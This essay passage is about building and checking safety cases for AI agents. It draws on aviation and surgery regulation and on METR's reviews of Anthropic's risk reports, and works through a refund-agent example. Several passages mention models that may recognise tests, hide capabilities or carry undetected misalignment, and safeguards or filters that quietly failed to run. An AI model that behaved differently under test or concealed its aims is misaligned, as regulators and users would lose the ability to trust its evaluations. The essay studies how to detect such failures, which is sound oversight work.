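Societies have long let people do dangerous work without being able to predict their actions. For example, no regulator can foresee what a surgeon will do when a patient suddenly starts to bleed. US rules allow the pilot in command to break any of the general flight rules during an in-flight emergency, as far as the emergency requires.

Regulators manage this freedom partly by licensing people only after training and tests. US airline pilots usually need 1,500 hours of flying, and European airlines test their pilots every six months. Employers also limit what people may do alone. A trainee surgeon operates under supervision, and a bank clerk needs a second signature for a large payment.

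Checklists make a few critical steps predictable and leave the rest to judgement. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item list. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant drop in deaths or complications at 101 hospitals. Ontario had asked hospitals to report publicly whether they used a checklist, and nearly all said they did. Staff may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, and auditing an AI agent's procedures carries the same risk.

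Incident reports help regulators find problems that tests missed. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, so pilots have a reason to report mistakes that hurt nobody.

Licensing carries over poorly to AI agents. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes, and examiners can rely on it because a person who handles those roads well can usually handle similar ones. An AI agent can fail at one kind of task while doing well at others that look much the same, as with the gift-card refunds. Every copy of the agent may also make the same mistake, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the policy affects only their own customers. A supplier may also replace the model behind an agent overnight, so the agent in use may not be the one that passed the test.

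Unlike a clerk, an AI agent can be tested in 30,000 conversations, and everything it sees and does can be recorded. Limited authority and incident reports carry over from human workers to AI agents much better than a licence does, because neither depends on the agent being like a person.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers have begun to examine arguments that resemble safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Three of the argument's eight claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and that safeguards would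 probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had called it very low in February. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

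In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples missing from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

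A regulator could accept METR's conclusion for the models it covered, but not for their successors. An argument that a model is too weak to do harm becomes less convincing as capabilities improve, and METR's measurements show them growing quickly. For the next model, a regulator would need the evidence about training and safeguards that the reviewers found lacking.

METR had previously assessed a risk report's conclusion separately from the argument for it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already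 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What an AI safety case should cover

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on predictability. Engineers specify the system in advance, the same inputs give the same outputs, and the argument stays valid until someone changes the design. But developers of AI systems discover many capabilities only after training, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not learn that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues therefore want safety cases to incorporate new results from testing and monitoring throughout a system's life.

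One proposal divides the work among three parties. The developer builds the safety case, a government body or accredited third party validates it, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can trace changes. The proposal allows different kinds of claims. A shop might claim that its agent can't exceed a payment limit, or that it makes fewer mistakes than the shop's employees. Comparisons need care because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many of the people or systems used as baselines never received formal certification.

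Habli and colleagues designed their BIG argument to join technical evidence to the wider effects of an AI system. The name stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, "integrated" means connecting the social and technical parts of the argument, and "grounded" means building on established safety practice. The argument has four parts:

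1. The ethical part covers who benefits, who bears the risks and how the developer justifies the trade-offs.
2. The system part covers hazards in the whole system and the controls that reduce them, such as monitoring and human oversight.
3. A third part covers models trained for one purpose, such as a fraud detector, and whether their training and test data suit it.
4. The last part covers general-purpose models, including their dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

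A shop that buys access to a language model has to rely on the model's developer for most of the fourth part of the safety case. Habli and colleagues criticise existing safety cases for frontier models because those cases concentrate on this part and examine capabilities apart from any particular use. Evidence that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon is valuable, but it doesn't help a shop decide whether the model should pay refunds.

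### A safety case for the refund agent

The example below applies these ideas to the refund agent, using illustrative numbers. Suppose the agent receives 500 refund requests a day, averaging $40, from customers who write in English about orders of up to $100. The shop's contract keeps the model's version fixed. The shop wants to show that the agent is safe enough to pay refunds without an employee approving each one.

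| Claim | Evidence | Failure it addresses | What would defeat it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than $25,000 between daily reviews | Code review and tests of the payment service | Large or repeated wrong payments, whatever their cause | Another route to the money, such as store credit | A software auditor, without access to the model |
| Fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in a wrong payment | 30,000 varied test conversations with no wrong payments | Mistakes that stay within the limits | Tests that the agent recognises, or new kinds of fraud | An outside laboratory with its own secret tests |
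| The agent follows mandatory procedures | Identity checks enforced by software, and a monthly audit of 300 complete records | Corrupt success | Missing records, or a check that wasn't running | An auditor with the original logs |
| The shop detects a rise in wrong payments and stops the agent | Daily review of 50 random runs, and practice stops | Changes after release | Reviewers who miss mistakes, or managers who keep the agent running | A regulator or payment company, using alarm records and an unannounced drill |

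For the first claim, the payment service subtracts each refund from an allowance of $25,000 and rejects any refund that exceeds what remains. It also allows only one refund per order, for no more than the price paid and only to the card used for the purchase. A wrong refund can then give a customer a free kettle but can't send money to an attacker's account.

The auditor should test what happens when requests arrive at the same time. If $60 remains and the service checks two $50 refunds at once, both may pass before it updates the balance. The claim also depends on the employee comparing the payments with the shop's records each day before renewing the allowance. If renewal became automatic, the limit would still hold each day, but the agent could lose more than $9 million in a year.

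The number of conversations for the second claim comes from the rule of three. At the claimed rate, the shop would make about 18 wrong payments a year, costing at most $1,800. If the test results are misleading, the first claim limits the damage. To make misleading results less likely, the laboratory should choose its conversations from real requests, include customers who lie, and check its automatic judge by planting wrong payments among the results. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that test results could be weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested, so the laboratory should also compare test runs with real ones.

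The audit behind the third claim provides much weaker statistical evidence. Finding no violations in 300 random records supports only an upper limit of about one in 100 on the violation rate. Software should therefore enforce the identity check on every run, so that auditors can look for violations that software can't easily detect, such as a false statement about the customer's legal rights.

Auditors must also confirm that the checks are running. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A written procedure would not have revealed this gap. The shop could send its payment service a forbidden test request every morning and confirm that the service blocks it.

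The fourth claim needs a rule that managers can't reinterpret when they are busy. Suppose reviewers check 1,500 runs in 30 days, and the shop stops the agent if they find two wrong payments in that time. If the agent still meets its claimed rate, they should find 0.15 wrong payments on average, and the chance of finding two or more is about 1%. If the true rate rises to one in 100, they will find the second wrong payment after about four days on average, by which time the agent will have made about 20. But if the rate rises only to one in 1,000, the rule has a 44% chance of stopping the agent in the first month. The shop could detect smaller changes sooner by checking more runs.

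When the agent stops, employees have to take over up to 500 requests a day. A practice stop shows whether they can. Without that practice, managers might ignore the rule because they fear a queue of angry customers more than a few wrong refunds.

The shop shouldn't multiply the claims' failure rates, because some could fail together. A forged delivery record might fool the agent, the automatic judge and the reviewers. The limit on total loss would still hold, since it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the forgery.

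Even if all four claims were true, the agent could be useless or unfair. An agent that refused every refund would stay within its allowance, make no wrong payments, follow the identity procedure and never trigger the stop rule. The ethical part of the BIG argument helps reveal this gap, because the four claims mostly protect the shop's money, while customers lose money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. The shop could add a limit of, say, one wrong refusal in 200 valid requests, which would take about 600 tests on valid requests with no wrong refusals to support, and let customers appeal to a person. It should test separately whether the agent refuses more valid requests from people who write poor English.

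### When a safety case persuades too well

The company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, so it has an incentive to choose favourable evidence. The standard example is the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking engineers to prove a system safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence. Asking them to look for ways it could be unsafe would counter this bias.

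Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach is a partial answer. Developers record *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and show how they resolved each one. The refund case follows this idea by listing what would defeat each claim. A company can still leave out the most damaging defeaters, so an outsider should add some. The law can also discourage omissions. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a company responsible for a self-driving car can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information.

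Some of the strongest critics of AI safety cases work in assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for safety cases in general is thin. Both groups want better safety cases rather than none. The alternative they have in mind is compliance with detailed rules, which would quickly go out of date in a field that changes every few months. But their position would be more convincing with experimental support. Researchers could plant serious flaws in realistic safety cases and test whether regulators find more of them when given the full safety case than when given the same evidence without an argument.

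### When companies aim at the threshold

Any fixed pass mark gives a company a reason to game the test. The shop could test one version of its agent after another and report only the one that passed, or decide after a bad result that a $3 overpayment doesn't count as wrong. It could also choose easier test customers.

Frontier developers have more freedom than this, because they write many of their own thresholds. Anthropic's August report includes a revised threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Nathan Calvin's objection that the company's revised safety policy drops its commitment to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. New evidence can justify revising a threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell such a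 revision from one made for convenience, especially when a model is close to the old limit.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to define their metrics and thresholds before testing. This is better than removing thresholds, because without them nobody could show that a company had missed one. A regulator could also require the shop to register each test in advance, report every failed attempt and let the laboratory keep its questions secret. A limit in the payment service is also harder to game than a test score, because the shop can't raise the limit by choosing easier customers.

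### What reviewers are allowed to see

METR's October review shows how much a reviewer can depend on the company it reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The veto is still a problem because the public can't know whether Anthropic would have let a harsher review appear.

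Access has improved since then. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company supplied extensive private information. It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

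Regulators don't have to rely on a company's goodwill, because the AI Act gives national authorities access to the documentation and data behind high-risk systems, and to source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. These powers are useful only if the authorities employ people who can interpret the evidence. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to read much of the redacted evidence, so a regulator with less experience would probably struggle too.

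How much access a regulator needs depends on the claim. An auditor can verify the refund agent's payment limit by checking the small piece of ordinary software that enforces it, without seeing the model. A laboratory can measure the rate of wrong payments if the shop lets it talk to the agent and see the payment records. Anthropic's claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment depends on how the company trained them and how they behave when used within the company, so a regulator who sees only the finished model has little chance of checking it.
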